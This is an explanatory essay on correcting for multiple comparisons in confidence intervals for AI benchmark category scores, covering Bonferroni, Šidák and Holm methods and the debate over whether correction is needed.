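# Correcting for multiple comparisons in confidence intervals across AI benchmark categories

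## Confidence intervals on benchmark categories and why many of them raise a problem

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers and researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Many benchmark reports break the overall score down into categories such as law, physics and coding. Some also give each category's score a confidence interval, which is a range around the score that allows for chance in which questions were on the test. These are usually 95% intervals, and by design about one in twenty of them will miss the value it should contain.

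Most readers can accept the chance that the confidence interval for a single score is wrong. But a report with twenty category intervals will quite probably contain at least one wrong interval, and readers can't tell which. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem and have worked on it since the 1950s, when John Tukey and Henry Scheffé did much of the early work. There are many ways to correct for it, but whether a benchmark report should use any of them is disputed.

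### What a category score estimates

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 law questions correctly. Its score on those questions is exactly 70%, but that score is an uncertain estimate of how well it answers legal questions in general, which is what a law firm choosing a model wants to know. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, maybe 67% or 74%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turned this idea into a framework that later papers build on or dispute. It treats the questions on a test as random draws from an infinite, hypothetical pool of possible questions, which Miller calls a super-population. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, calls it the "question universe". The goal is to estimate the model's true accuracy in the category, which is the average score it would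 get across the whole pool. Its score on the 200 questions is an estimate of that average.

The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions. The 95% confidence interval then runs from *p* − 1.96 × SE to *p* + 1.96 × SE. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that an average over many independent questions approximately follows: 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

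This standard error reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers, since many models answer the same question differently on different attempts. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. In that case, a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the results therefore shrinks the error considerably, but never below the part that comes from the choice of questions.

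The 95% describes how often the procedure for computing the interval succeeds. If we repeatedly drew a fresh set of 200 law questions, tested the same model on each set and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. This does not mean that the one interval in the report has a 95% chance of containing it, a misreading that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes as common. That interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which also requires a prior assumption about the accuracy. Since about 5% of confidence intervals miss the true value in the long run, the expected number of misses grows with the number of intervals.

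The pool of questions is imagined for convenience, and sometimes it describes a benchmark poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% had used random sampling for at least some of their questions. One of its examples of what can go wrong is AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would do on the same problems with bigger numbers. A confidence interval, corrected or not, doesn't account for this kind of error, because it covers only the chance variation in which questions are drawn.

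An evaluator can also measure performance on only the questions in the test, without treating them as a sample from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two aims. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy and performance across the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also have to account for the selection of questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The formula above suits generalized accuracy and gives intervals that are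 too wide for benchmark accuracy. A heading like "law" or "physics" suggests that the score applies beyond the questions on the test, so generalized accuracy is the natural target for a category score.

### Twenty categories and two models

Suppose a model answers a benchmark with 20 categories of 200 questions each, 4,000 questions in all. If it scores 70% in one category, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 70% plus or minus 6.4 points (63.6% to 76.4%). If it also scores 70% overall, the standard error of the overall score is only 0.7 points, and the interval is plus or minus 1.4 points. Category scores are therefore much less precise than the overall score, even before any correction for multiple comparisons.

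Many categories have fewer than 200 questions. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, which has around 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Even with 200 questions, modest differences between models are hard to detect. In one of Miller's worked examples, two models each answer 198 questions once. Under Miller's assumptions about how scores vary, the true gap between the models must be at least 13.2 points for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If each model answers every question ten times, the required gap falls to 7.5 points.

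Now count the errors. Each of A's 20 intervals has a 5% chance of missing A's true accuracy in its category, so the expected number of misses is 20 × 0.05 = 1. That is true however the errors in different categories are related. The chance of at least one miss does depend on how they are related, and the simplest case is independence, where a miss in law has no bearing on whether there is a miss in physics. The chance that all 20 intervals are right is then 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%, which leaves

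$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or a 64% chance that at least one interval is wrong. By the same arithmetic there is a 38% chance of exactly one miss and a 26% chance of two or more. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, an introductory text on the subject, gives the general form for false positives: with *m* independent tests, each with an error rate of α, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*, provided there is no real effect in any of them. The figure climbs quickly. It is 23% for five categories, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

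The 64% figure is wrong if the errors tend to move together. In the extreme case, the 20 intervals are always all right or all wrong. The chance of any miss is then only 5%, but when one interval misses, all 20 do, so the expected number of misses is still one.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is pointwise, meaning that its guarantee applies to that interval alone. Simultaneous 95% intervals are wider, and their guarantee applies to the whole set, with a 95% probability that every interval contains its true value. A table of 20 pointwise intervals can look the same as a table of 20 simultaneous ones except for the interval widths, so readers must rely on the caption to know which guarantee applies.

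### Scores and differences between scores

People use the phrase "multiple comparisons" for two different situations. In one, a report covers only model A and gives 20 scores with 20 intervals. The report compares nothing, but at least one interval may miss the true accuracy for its category.

When a report adds model B, readers want to know whether A is better than B in each category, so the relevant interval is the one for the difference between their scores. A simple way to get the standard error of that difference is to square the standard errors of the two scores, add them and take the square root. With both models near 70%, this gives 4.6 points, and an interval of plus or minus 9.0 points around the observed gap. Because A and B answered the same questions, an analyst who has the individual answers can usually do better by computing the gap question by question, as a paired difference.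 Checking whether the interval excludes zero is equivalent to a significance test at the 5% level, and if it does, the report can declare one model the winner in that category.

The usual concern when comparing two models is a false positive, which means declaring a winner in a category where the true gap is zero. A confidence interval is wrong whenever it misses the true value, which is a broader kind of error. If the interval for the gap in coding runs from 1 to 19 points in A's favour and the true gap is half a point in A's favour, the interval misses and badly exaggerates A's lead, but it still picks the right winner. That error would not harm someone choosing between the models on coding alone, but it would harm someone deciding whether A's lead justifies a higher price.

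The number of possible differences also grows much faster than the number of scores. A reader who wonders whether model A is better at law than at physics is making one of 190 possible comparisons between pairs of 20 categories. Nine models form 36 pairs, so comparing every pair in each of 20 categories gives 720 differences. If all nine models were equally good in every category, testing each difference at the 5% level would still produce 36 false positives on average.

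### Families and error rates

Before making any correction, an analyst has to choose a family, which is the set of intervals or tests over which to control an error rate. In the example with A and B, the obvious family is the 20 category gaps, but the choice depends on how people will use the results and cannot be determined from the data. A hospital that reads only the medicine row has a family of one, while a company that will announce every category in which its model wins has a family of at least 20.

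*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library of the same name, shows that the number of comparisons can determine whether a gap counts as significant. It ranks nine older models by their published scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with 14,042 questions. The ranking highlights the eight gaps between neighbours, but the paper treats all 36 pairwise gaps as the family to correct for, on the principle that a correction should cover every comparison performed, including any that go unreported. After correction, three of the eight neighbouring gaps are not significant. One is the 1.3-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. With that many questions, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.6 points, so the gap is more than twice its standard error and would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. Corrected for all 36 comparisons, its p-value, the probability of a gap at least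 that large if the models were equal, is 0.065, just above the 0.05 limit.

The family-wise error rate is one way to measure errors across a family. It is the probability of at least one error anywhere in the family, so one error counts the same as ten. An error is a false positive for a test and a missed true value for an interval. The 64% above is a family-wise error rate, and simultaneous intervals hold this rate to 5%.

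The false discovery rate, a less strict measure, is the expected share of false positives among the differences that a report declares real, counted as zero if the report declares none. The two rates are equal when A and B are equally good in all 20 categories, because any declared difference is then false. In that case, with independent errors and no correction, both rates are 64%.

The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate differ when some of the gaps are real. Suppose A and B truly differ in ten categories and are equal in the other ten, and the uncorrected tests detect eight of the ten real gaps. The ten categories without a real gap produce half a false positive on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, so the family-wise error rate is far above 5%. The false discovery rate is only about 5%, because a false positive, when one occurs, is listed with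 eight correct findings. Whether this is a problem depends on how the report is used. If readers only want a rough idea of which model wins where, one dubious entry in nine may be tolerable. If a single false entry could lead to a bad purchase or a false claim about safety, the 40% is the relevant figure. Hemerik writes that holding the false discovery rate to 5% is a much weaker guarantee than holding the family-wise error rate to 5%.

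### Where AI evaluation starts from

Most benchmark papers have not reported uncertainty, so there are usually no intervals to correct for multiple comparisons. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure may not describe current practice very well, because the review covered papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences only up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. People still quote it, including Arawjo (2026) in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo calls statistics "an afterthought" in AI evaluation and notes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now ask evaluators for confidence intervals, but complains that such calls often don't say which methods to use.

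Miller's paper is the closest thing to a standard method for computing error bars, and its main example shows the method's limits. The example compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks: MATH (mathematical reasoning), HumanEval (Python coding) and MGSM (grade-school mathematics in several languages). Galleon wins on MATH by 2.5 points, while Dreadnought wins on HumanEval by 3.1 points and on MGSM by 2.7. On a quick reading, Dreadnought looks like the better model because it wins two of the three benchmarks, and by slightly larger margins.

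Miller then computes a 95% interval for each difference. For MATH, which has 5,000 questions, the interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points in Galleon's favour. The intervals for HumanEval (164 questions) and MGSM (2,500 questions, many of them translations of one another) both include zero. Galleon's win on MATH is therefore the only difference that stands out from the noise, which is the opposite of what the quick reading suggested.

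This is a good argument for error bars, but it involves three separate tests at the 5% level, and Miller does not discuss how multiple tests affect the error rate. If the two models were equal on all three benchmarks and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false winner would be 14%. The conclusion holds here because the MATH gap is about 3.6 times its standard error and would remain significant after any ordinary correction for three tests. With 20 categories of 200 questions, many gaps will be much closer to the significance threshold, and the chance of at least one false winner rises to 64% under the same assumptions.

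Some newer software corrects for multiple comparisons. The *evalci* library applies a correction across all pairs of models, and Arawjo's *evalstats* package widens the intervals for pairwise differences so that they hold simultaneously. An evaluator who uses either tool can therefore report a different winner than one who follows Miller, even from the same scores.

A more basic problem is that the bell-curve approximation behind the 1.96 becomes inaccurate for small categories. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a model gets every question right. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix these errors, so small categories first need a better interval, such as the Wilson interval (a different formula for proportions) or a Bayesian interval. Bowyer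 and colleagues recommend both.

There are three positions on how to handle 20 intervals that are each sound on their own. One is to widen them until there is a 95% probability that all 20 contain their true values, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance among them. Another is to leave the intervals unchanged, on the grounds that each category is a separate question and wider intervals hide real differences. The third is to estimate all the categories together in one statistical model, which pulls the noisier estimates towards the overall average.

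## The case for correcting

Supporters of correction base their case on how people read results tables. Few readers of a table with 20 categories have one row in mind beforehand. Most look for unusually high or low scores, then rely on the intervals beside them. Supporters think the 95% coverage stated in the caption should hold for whichever rows readers pick out this way.

Simultaneous 95% intervals have at least a 95% chance of all containing their true values. If all 20 intervals do, then so does any interval a reader picks. The chance that the picked interval misses its true value is therefore at most 5%, even if the reader chose the row because it looked odd.

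Claims about the whole table need the same protection. Suppose a developer uses the lower ends of 20 pointwise intervals to claim that its model scores "at least 60% in every category". Each lower end is too high about 2.5% of the time, so if the 20 categories are independent, the chance that at least one is too high is 40%.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, corrected for multiple comparisons across languages. They sent 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial AI interfaces that return a probability for every possible answer. An application can handle a request automatically when the top probability reaches 0.9 and pass it to a person otherwise. They compared the share handled automatically in each of the other 50 languages with the share in English, which meant 50 comparisons for each interface. Testing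 them one at a time, they write, "would flag some differences by chance", so they widened the intervals to give a 95% probability that all 50 contained the true differences. The automatic share was lower than in English in all 50 languages on every interface, and the widened intervals excluded zero for 44 to 47 of them. The correction removed few findings because many of the gaps were large, up to 32 percentage points on one interface.

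### How Bonferroni and Šidák widen the intervals

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to get simultaneous intervals. It rests on the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. Write *A*₁ for the event that interval 1 misses its true value, *A*₂ for a miss by interval 2, and so on up to *A*ₘ. Then

$$P(\text{at least one miss}) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_m)$$

The sum on the right counts each outcome once for every miss it contains, so it can be larger than the true probability but never smaller. If each interval has an error allowance of α/*m*, where α is the total allowance, usually 5%, the sum is *m* × α/*m* = α. The chance of any miss is therefore at most α. The argument assumes nothing about how the misses are related, so it works whether the category errors are independent or correlated.

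With 20 categories, each interval gets an allowance of 5%/20, or 0.25%, which makes it a 99.75% interval. Half of the allowance goes to each side, and the point on the bell curve with 0.125% of the area beyond it lies 3.02 standard deviations from the centre. In general, the multiplier that replaces 1.96 is

$$c = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{2m}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve into the point with that share below it. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses this formula as one of its two ways to build simultaneous intervals, and its experiments report no pointwise intervals at all.

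For a model that scores 70% on 200 law questions, the interval grows from plus or minus 6.4 points to plus or minus 9.8, and now runs from 60.2% to 79.8%. The interval for the gap between two such models grows from plus or minus 9.0 points to plus or minus 13.9. The same arithmetic gives the widths for other numbers of categories:

| Intervals in the set | Error allowance for each | Multiplier | Interval around 70% on 200 questions |
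|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | ±6.4 points |
| 5 | 1% | 2.58 | ±8.3 points |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.81 | ±9.1 points |
| 20 | 0.25% | 3.02 | ±9.8 points |
| 50 | 0.1% | 3.29 | ±10.7 points |

The first few comparisons widen the intervals most. Going from one interval to five adds about two points, while going from 20 to 50 adds less than one. An analyst who can't decide whether a report makes 20 comparisons or 50 will therefore get similar intervals either way. The total widening is still substantial, since a category would need about 475 questions instead of 200 to get back to plus or minus 6.4 points.

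The Šidák correction is slightly less strict, but it assumes that the misses are independent. If each interval has an error allowance of *a*, the chance that all *m* intervals are right is then (1 − *a*)^*m*. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for *a* gives

$$a = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

For 20 intervals, Šidák sets *a* at 0.256% instead of Bonferroni's 0.25%, which lowers the multiplier from 3.023 to 3.016 and narrows the law interval by about two hundredths of a point on each side. With independent errors, Bonferroni gives a 4.9% chance of at least one miss among 20 intervals, close to the 5% target, so the common criticism that it is far too cautious doesn't hold in that case. Hemerik warns that Šidák can let through too many errors under some kinds of dependence, roughly when the p-values are negatively correlated. Bonferroni avoids this risk, but its intervals are wider than necessary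 when errors strongly rise and fall together. Max-t methods, which estimate that dependence from the data, can then give narrower intervals.

### Holm's method

Bonferroni works for significance tests too. With 20 categories, an analyst declares a winner only where the p-value is at or below 0.0025. Hemerik shows that this is stricter than necessary when some of the gaps are real, because only the categories without a real gap can produce a false positive. If models A and B truly differ in ten of the 20, each of the other ten has at most a 0.25% chance of a false positive, so by the union bound the family-wise error rate is at most 2.5%.

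Sture Holm published a method in 1979 that uses this slack. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*m*, as in the Bonferroni correction. If it passes, the analyst compares the next one with the looser threshold α/(*m* − 1), the one after that with α/(*m* − 2), and so on. The analyst stops at the first failure and declares significant only the gaps that have already passed. Methods that work through the sorted p-values in this way are called step-down methods.

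One of Hemerik's exercises has five p-values: 0.010, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.245. Bonferroni compares each with 0.01, so only the smallest passes. Holm compares the smallest with 0.01, the second with 0.0125 and the third with 0.0167. The first two pass and the procedure stops when the third fails, so Holm finds one more difference than Bonferroni.

Holm's thresholds can loosen from step to step while the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. The proof uses the union bound again. Let *N* be the number of categories with no real gap. The chance that any of their p-values is at or below α/*N* is at most *N* × α/*N*, or 5%, so at least 95% of the time all of them are above α/*N*. When they are, the first step cannot declare a false winner, because Holm's first threshold, α/*m*, is no larger than α/*N*. As long as every declared winner is real, all *N* categories without a gap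 remain in the list, so the next threshold is also at most α/*N*. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so Holm makes no false positives in these cases.

Holm's method finds everything that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, without extra assumptions. But when Hemerik tested 279 possible influences on house prices in Ames, Iowa, both methods found the same 36.

Papers usually report Holm's results as adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The analyst multiplies the smallest p-value by *m*, the next by *m* − 1 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. In the exercise, 0.010 becomes 0.050. The next p-value, 0.012, becomes 0.048, which the analyst raises to 0.050. An adjusted p-value therefore depends partly on the other results in the family.

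### Why Holm has no simple intervals

The same dependence on other results makes it hard to draw confidence intervals that match Holm's tests. An ordinary confidence interval is the set of all gaps that a test would not reject. Under Bonferroni, the test for coding uses a threshold of 0.0025 whatever happens in the other 19 categories, so the matching interval is always a 99.75% interval. Under Holm, the threshold for coding depends on how many categories had smaller p-values and passed, so there is no fixed confidence level for the interval.

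Statisticians have constructed simultaneous intervals that match Holm's test, but Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024) describe a defect in them in *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures*. The bound for a rejected hypothesis is informative only if the method rejects every hypothesis in the family. Suppose A beats B significantly in coding but not in all 20 categories. The bound for coding is then zero, so the reader learns only that A is better, which the test had already established, and not how small the lead might be. Brannath and colleagues propose a compromise that always gives informative bounds and detects more than Bonferroni, but it requires a different test from Holm's.

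AI papers tend to avoid the problem by correcting only the p-values, not the intervals. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), on connecting language models with time-series data, applies Holm to the p-values of its ten primary comparisons and keeps every interval pointwise. *More Than Just Style* (2026), on personality in language models, also prints Holm-adjusted p-values beside uncorrected intervals. Both papers label their intervals correctly. The mismatch was harmless for the ten primary comparisons in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, because even the largest adjusted p-value was below one in a billion.

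Closer results can look contradictory when a table pairs uncorrected intervals with corrected p-values. Suppose A leads B by 11 points in law, with a standard error of 4.6 points. The pointwise interval runs from 2 to 20 points and excludes zero, which suggests a clear win for A. The p-value is about 0.016, but Bonferroni multiplies it by 20 to get 0.33, which is not significant. The Bonferroni interval runs from about −3 to 25 points and includes zero, so it agrees with the corrected test.

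Intervals and p-values can also disagree when an analyst corrects both. Arawjo's *evalstats* package uses Šidák for its simultaneous intervals and more powerful step-down methods for its p-values, so a gap could pass the corrected test while its interval still includes zero. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on language-model evaluation, tests whether candidate decision rules keep their risk of error below 2.5%. One rule passes under Holm, though only after six others have passed, but its Bonferroni bound excludes it, so the choice of correction determines which rule the paper selects.

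### The argument from Spotify

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, treats the agreement between tests and intervals as the main reason to prefer Bonferroni. Schultzberg works on Spotify's experimentation platform, where teams try a change on some users and compare them with others. A significant improvement of 4.5% might have an interval from 4.1% to 4.9%, which means the change is worth making whichever end is closer to the truth, or one from 0.1% to 9.0%, which leaves open whether the change does anything noticeable. Bonferroni gives each metric an interval that excludes zero exactly when the corrected test is significant. Schultzberg says this is why Spotify's platform offers no other correction. He also cites a European Medicines Agency guideline that recommends Bonferroni intervals over the ones built to match Holm.

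His other practical argument is that an analyst can plan a sample size by replacing α with α/*m* in the usual formula, without needing to know anything else. A benchmark designer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between two models that score around 70% needs about 330 questions per category without correction, and about 630 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories. These figures ignore any correlation between the two models' answers, so a design that uses paired differences would usually need fewer questions.

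The agreement between tests and intervals is mathematical, so it holds for benchmarks too. It is less certain that the loss of power is acceptable, because Schultzberg's evidence comes from product experiments at Spotify. A typical experiment there has two metrics that could justify launching a change, and even then Bonferroni led to somewhat fewer launches than Holm would have (23.1% of comparisons against 27.7%). Schultzberg concedes that his case weakens at eight or more such metrics, when a result must be at least about 2.73 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and he advises cutting the list. A team at Spotify can often do that, but a benchmark with 20 categories usually has them because people want a result for each one.

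### What correction does to model comparisons

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of a correction on benchmark data from five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The data cover four tasks from a public leaderboard: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). Five models form ten pairs, which makes 40 comparisons across the four tasks. Kotawala had the individual answers, so could use paired differences for every comparison.

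Kotawala sorts the comparisons into "resolved" and "unresolved", a stricter division than significant and non-significant. For each pair of models, he calculates how many questions a benchmark would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the observed one, with a test at the 5% level. If the benchmark has fewer, the pair is unresolved. A resolved gap must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% target). On HellaSwag, for example, gemma-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.049, just significant, but the benchmark has only about half the questions it would need to resolve a gap of that size.

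Without correction, 11 of the 40 comparisons are unresolved. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.227, so the gap needed to resolve a comparison rises from 2.80 to about 4.07 standard errors. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, each comparison needs (4.07/2.80)², or about 2.11, times as many questions. The number of unresolved comparisons rises to 14. Of the three added, two have gaps of 2 to 5 points and one has a gap of 5 to 15 points. All six comparisons with gaps above 15 points stay resolved. At most 14 comparisons would fail an ordinary significance test after correction, because any gap below 3.227 standard errors is also below 4.07.

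Even after Bonferroni, 26 of the 40 comparisons pass a demanding standard, which is encouraging for supporters of correction. Kotawala found that paired tests needed fewer questions than the formula for unpaired data, by a median factor of 2.15. On this leaderboard, switching to paired differences therefore saves about as many questions as the correction adds.

Kotawala's second dataset covers ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking are unresolved, with or without a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons. By Kotawala's figures, correcting for all 45 pairs would leave one more gap unresolved, between the models in fifth and sixth place. Resolving that gap requires 5,787 questions before correction and about 12,400 after it, which is more than MMLU-Pro contains.

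Pairing also matters for the *evalci* ranking of nine models on MMLU, where three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. The sources gave only each model's overall accuracy, so the analysis reconstructed a list of right and wrong answers to match each total and ran unpaired tests.

The three gaps are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points wide. Their ordinary p-values, estimated from the published accuracies, are between about 0.02 and 0.03, so all eight gaps would have counted as significant without a correction. Under Holm, the other 33 comparisons are significant, but the smallest remaining p-value narrowly misses the next threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Its adjusted value of 0.065 carries over to the other two, so the paper reports the same figure for all three.

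Paired data might well have reversed these conclusions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and subtracting one model's scores from another's removes much of that shared variation. The paper therefore presents three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps. In Kotawala's data, correlations between the answers of closely ranked models ranged from about 0.45 to 0.99. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1.3-point gap would be 3.4 standard errors instead of 2.4, which exceeds even the Bonferroni threshold for 36 comparisons (3.20). The *evalci* result is good evidence that correction can change a ranking, but weaker evidence that these particular models are too close to separate.

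*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small models using paired answers to the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three results, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, is fragile, because a different but equally defensible statistical model of the same data gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

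We can't tell from real data which of the two lost differences were false, so Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions, where any declared winner is a mistake. Uncorrected tests on the six pairs produced at least one false winner in 19.2% of 2,000 runs, and Bonferroni reduced that to 4.2%. The uncorrected rate is below the 26% that six independent tests would give because tests on pairs that share a model tend to err together.

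### Few studies correct across categories

Most of this evidence concerns comparisons between models, while the table of 20 categories raises a different problem. Mandujano Reyes's questions come from 14 subjects, but he uses the subjects only to group related questions and doesn't estimate a score for each. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design, applies the Holm correction to the 28 pairs of its eight models, separately for each metric, and treats its finer breakdowns as descriptive. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction across pairs of models, but separately within each benchmark, so a reader who looks for striking differences across all its benchmarks has no overall guarantee against false positives.

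Kotawala's 40 comparisons come closer to the case of category scores, because they cover four tasks as well as ten pairs of models. Yao and colleagues come closest, with languages as the categories, though their intervals are for differences from English and most category tables have no such baseline. The mathematics of Bonferroni still applies to category scores. There is no record of how often the correction would change what readers conclude from a table of subjects, or agreement on which tables need it. Kotawala's reporting checklist lists a correction as "required for family-level claims only".

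## The case for leaving each interval uncorrected

Opponents of correction doubt that a table of categories makes any claim about the family as a whole. Their arguments come mostly from epidemiology. Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued against correction in its first issue, in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), and again in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014). Perneger (1998) added several arguments in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*. Researchers often cite the 1990 and 1998 articles when they leave their tests uncorrected. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, found nine papers that defend the practice with an identical sentence and cite Rothman as the authority.

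### A reader who only wants the law score

Suppose a law firm only wants the law score. A Bonferroni correction for 20 categories widens that score's interval from plus or minus 6.4 points to plus or minus 9.8, even though the legal questions and the answers are the same.

Perneger thinks this is absurd. If a blood test finds that a patient has too few red cells, nobody would call the result normal just because the doctor had also ordered a platelet count. In his view, the evidence for a finding doesn't depend on how many other tests the researcher ran.

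Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, makes this argument more formally. If there is no real gap in the law category, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and running a million other tests doesn't change that. More tests do raise the chance of an error somewhere in the set. Rubin concludes that a correction is necessary only for a claim that any one significant result would establish, such as "A and B differ in at least one category". Researchers who correct and then discuss each result separately lose statistical power without any benefit. He cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 articles that used corrections, all of which interpreted their tests individually.

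The problem is worse with step-down methods such as Holm's, where whether one comparison is significant can depend on the results of the others. *EnvOS* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that operate computers, puts 12 comparisons in one Holm family. One of them has a p-value of about 0.031 and would be significant by itself. But another has a p-value of 1 and ranks behind it, so Holm multiplies the 0.031 by at least two. The adjusted value is at least 0.0625, so the comparison can't be significant whatever the results of the other ten.

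Supporters of correction have two replies. The first is that Rubin understates what a corrected analysis can support. Frane points out that the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive no matter how many of the gaps are real, so an analyst can name the categories in which A wins rather than claim only that A wins in at least one.

The other reply, which I find more persuasive, depends on how the reader came to look at law. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, describe a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients function day to day. The Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07, so none of the ten is significant. If another research group that works only on that index asked for the data, it would be making one comparison and could reasonably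 call the result significant. But if the first group had contacted the second because the index had the smallest p-value, the correction would apply again.

A law firm that asked for a model's law score before the benchmark test can use the pointwise interval. If the developer's sales team calls the firm because law was the model's best of 20 categories, the pointwise interval no longer has its nominal 95% coverage.

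Some supporters of simultaneous intervals would not object to the first half of that. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (Zivich, Cole and colleagues, 2025) recommends ordinary intervals when the question concerns a single quantity. So the argument works only for readers who choose their category before seeing the scores, and a publisher can't know which readers will do that.

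### What counts as a family

Perneger also asks which tests an analyst should count. The family could include tests that the researchers ran but didn't publish, tests in other papers from the same study, tests in papers they haven't written yet, or every test they have run in their lives. He predicts that routine correction would lead cynical researchers to publish one p-value at a time.

The width of a Bonferroni interval depends on how many comparisons the family includes. In a family of 20 categories, the interval for the gap between two models in law is plus or minus 13.9 points. If the report compares nine models in every category, the family has 720 gaps and the interval grows to plus or minus 18.2 points. It could grow further if a laboratory that publishes five such reports a year treated all their gaps as one family.

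Even fields that correct strictly do so inconsistently. Pawitan and Sjölander give the example of genetic studies that test around a million variants for links to a disease or trait. These studies use a p-value threshold of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. But researchers usually apply this threshold to each trait separately, without adjusting it for the number of traits they studied.

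Frane replies that the choice of family is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size or of the smallest effect worth caring about. Grouping every test in a career into one family is extreme, but so is treating each test as its own family. Zivich and colleagues argue that the scientific question should determine the family. In one of their examples, a researcher asks whether a treatment works differently in men and women. An ordinary interval is enough if the report gives only the difference between the two effects, but they recommend simultaneous intervals if it gives the effect for each sex.

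Applied to benchmarks, this means working backwards from what the report claims:

| Claim | Gaps it depends on | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B in law, which the evaluator named before testing | 1 | None |
| A beats B in the categories listed as wins | 20 | For 20 |
| A beats B in every category | 20, all of which must be significant | None |
| These are all the wins among nine models | 720 | For 720 |

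The claim in the third row needs no correction because it requires A to beat B in every category. If A doesn't really beat B in physics, for example, the claim can only pass if the physics test gives a false positive, and that test has its usual error rate. Frane makes the same point about drugs that must succeed on every outcome to win approval.

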